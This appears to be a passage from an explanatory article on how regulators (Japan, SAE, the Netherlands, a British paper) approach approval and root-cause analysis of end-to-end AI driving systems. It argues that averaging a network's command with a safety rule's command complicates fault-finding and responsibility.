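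Regulators are still discussing explainability. In October 2026, Japan sent the UN working group a paper about end-to-end systems, in the car industry's sense. Japan listed concerns about limited visibility into decisions, reproducibility and finding the cause of accidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a later update, there is broad agreement that explainability and root-cause analysis matter, but also that the existing regulation generally applies to end-to-end systems and should not treat them as a special case. The group expects to finish its final draft amendments by January 2029.

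A more concrete proposal from the engineering association SAE, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require the manufacturer to analyse and explain the root cause of any collision involving the driving system during testing before approval. If the system helped cause the collision, the manufacturer would also have to show that it had dealt with the causes. A full log of both commands would help with the analysis, but if the average of two safe commands was unsafe, the remedy would be to change the averaging formula.

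The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's processes, such as data handling, testing and change control. The proposal is meant to avoid a new approval for every model update. It aligns with existing standards, including ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics. This approach would suit a verified shield, because the proof still holds when the network is replaced. When the network's output is averaged with a rule's, a new network changes the executed command wherever its output differs from the old one's.

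Approving driving systems separately from the vehicles that use them, an option considered in a British paper, would divide responsibility between suppliers and carmakers. The paper lists three problems with this, which are the difficulty of splitting the requirements, possible withholding of information and unclear legal responsibility. Averaging would make these problems worse if one company supplied the network and another the rule. After the collision at the crossing, each company could correctly show that its own command had been safe.
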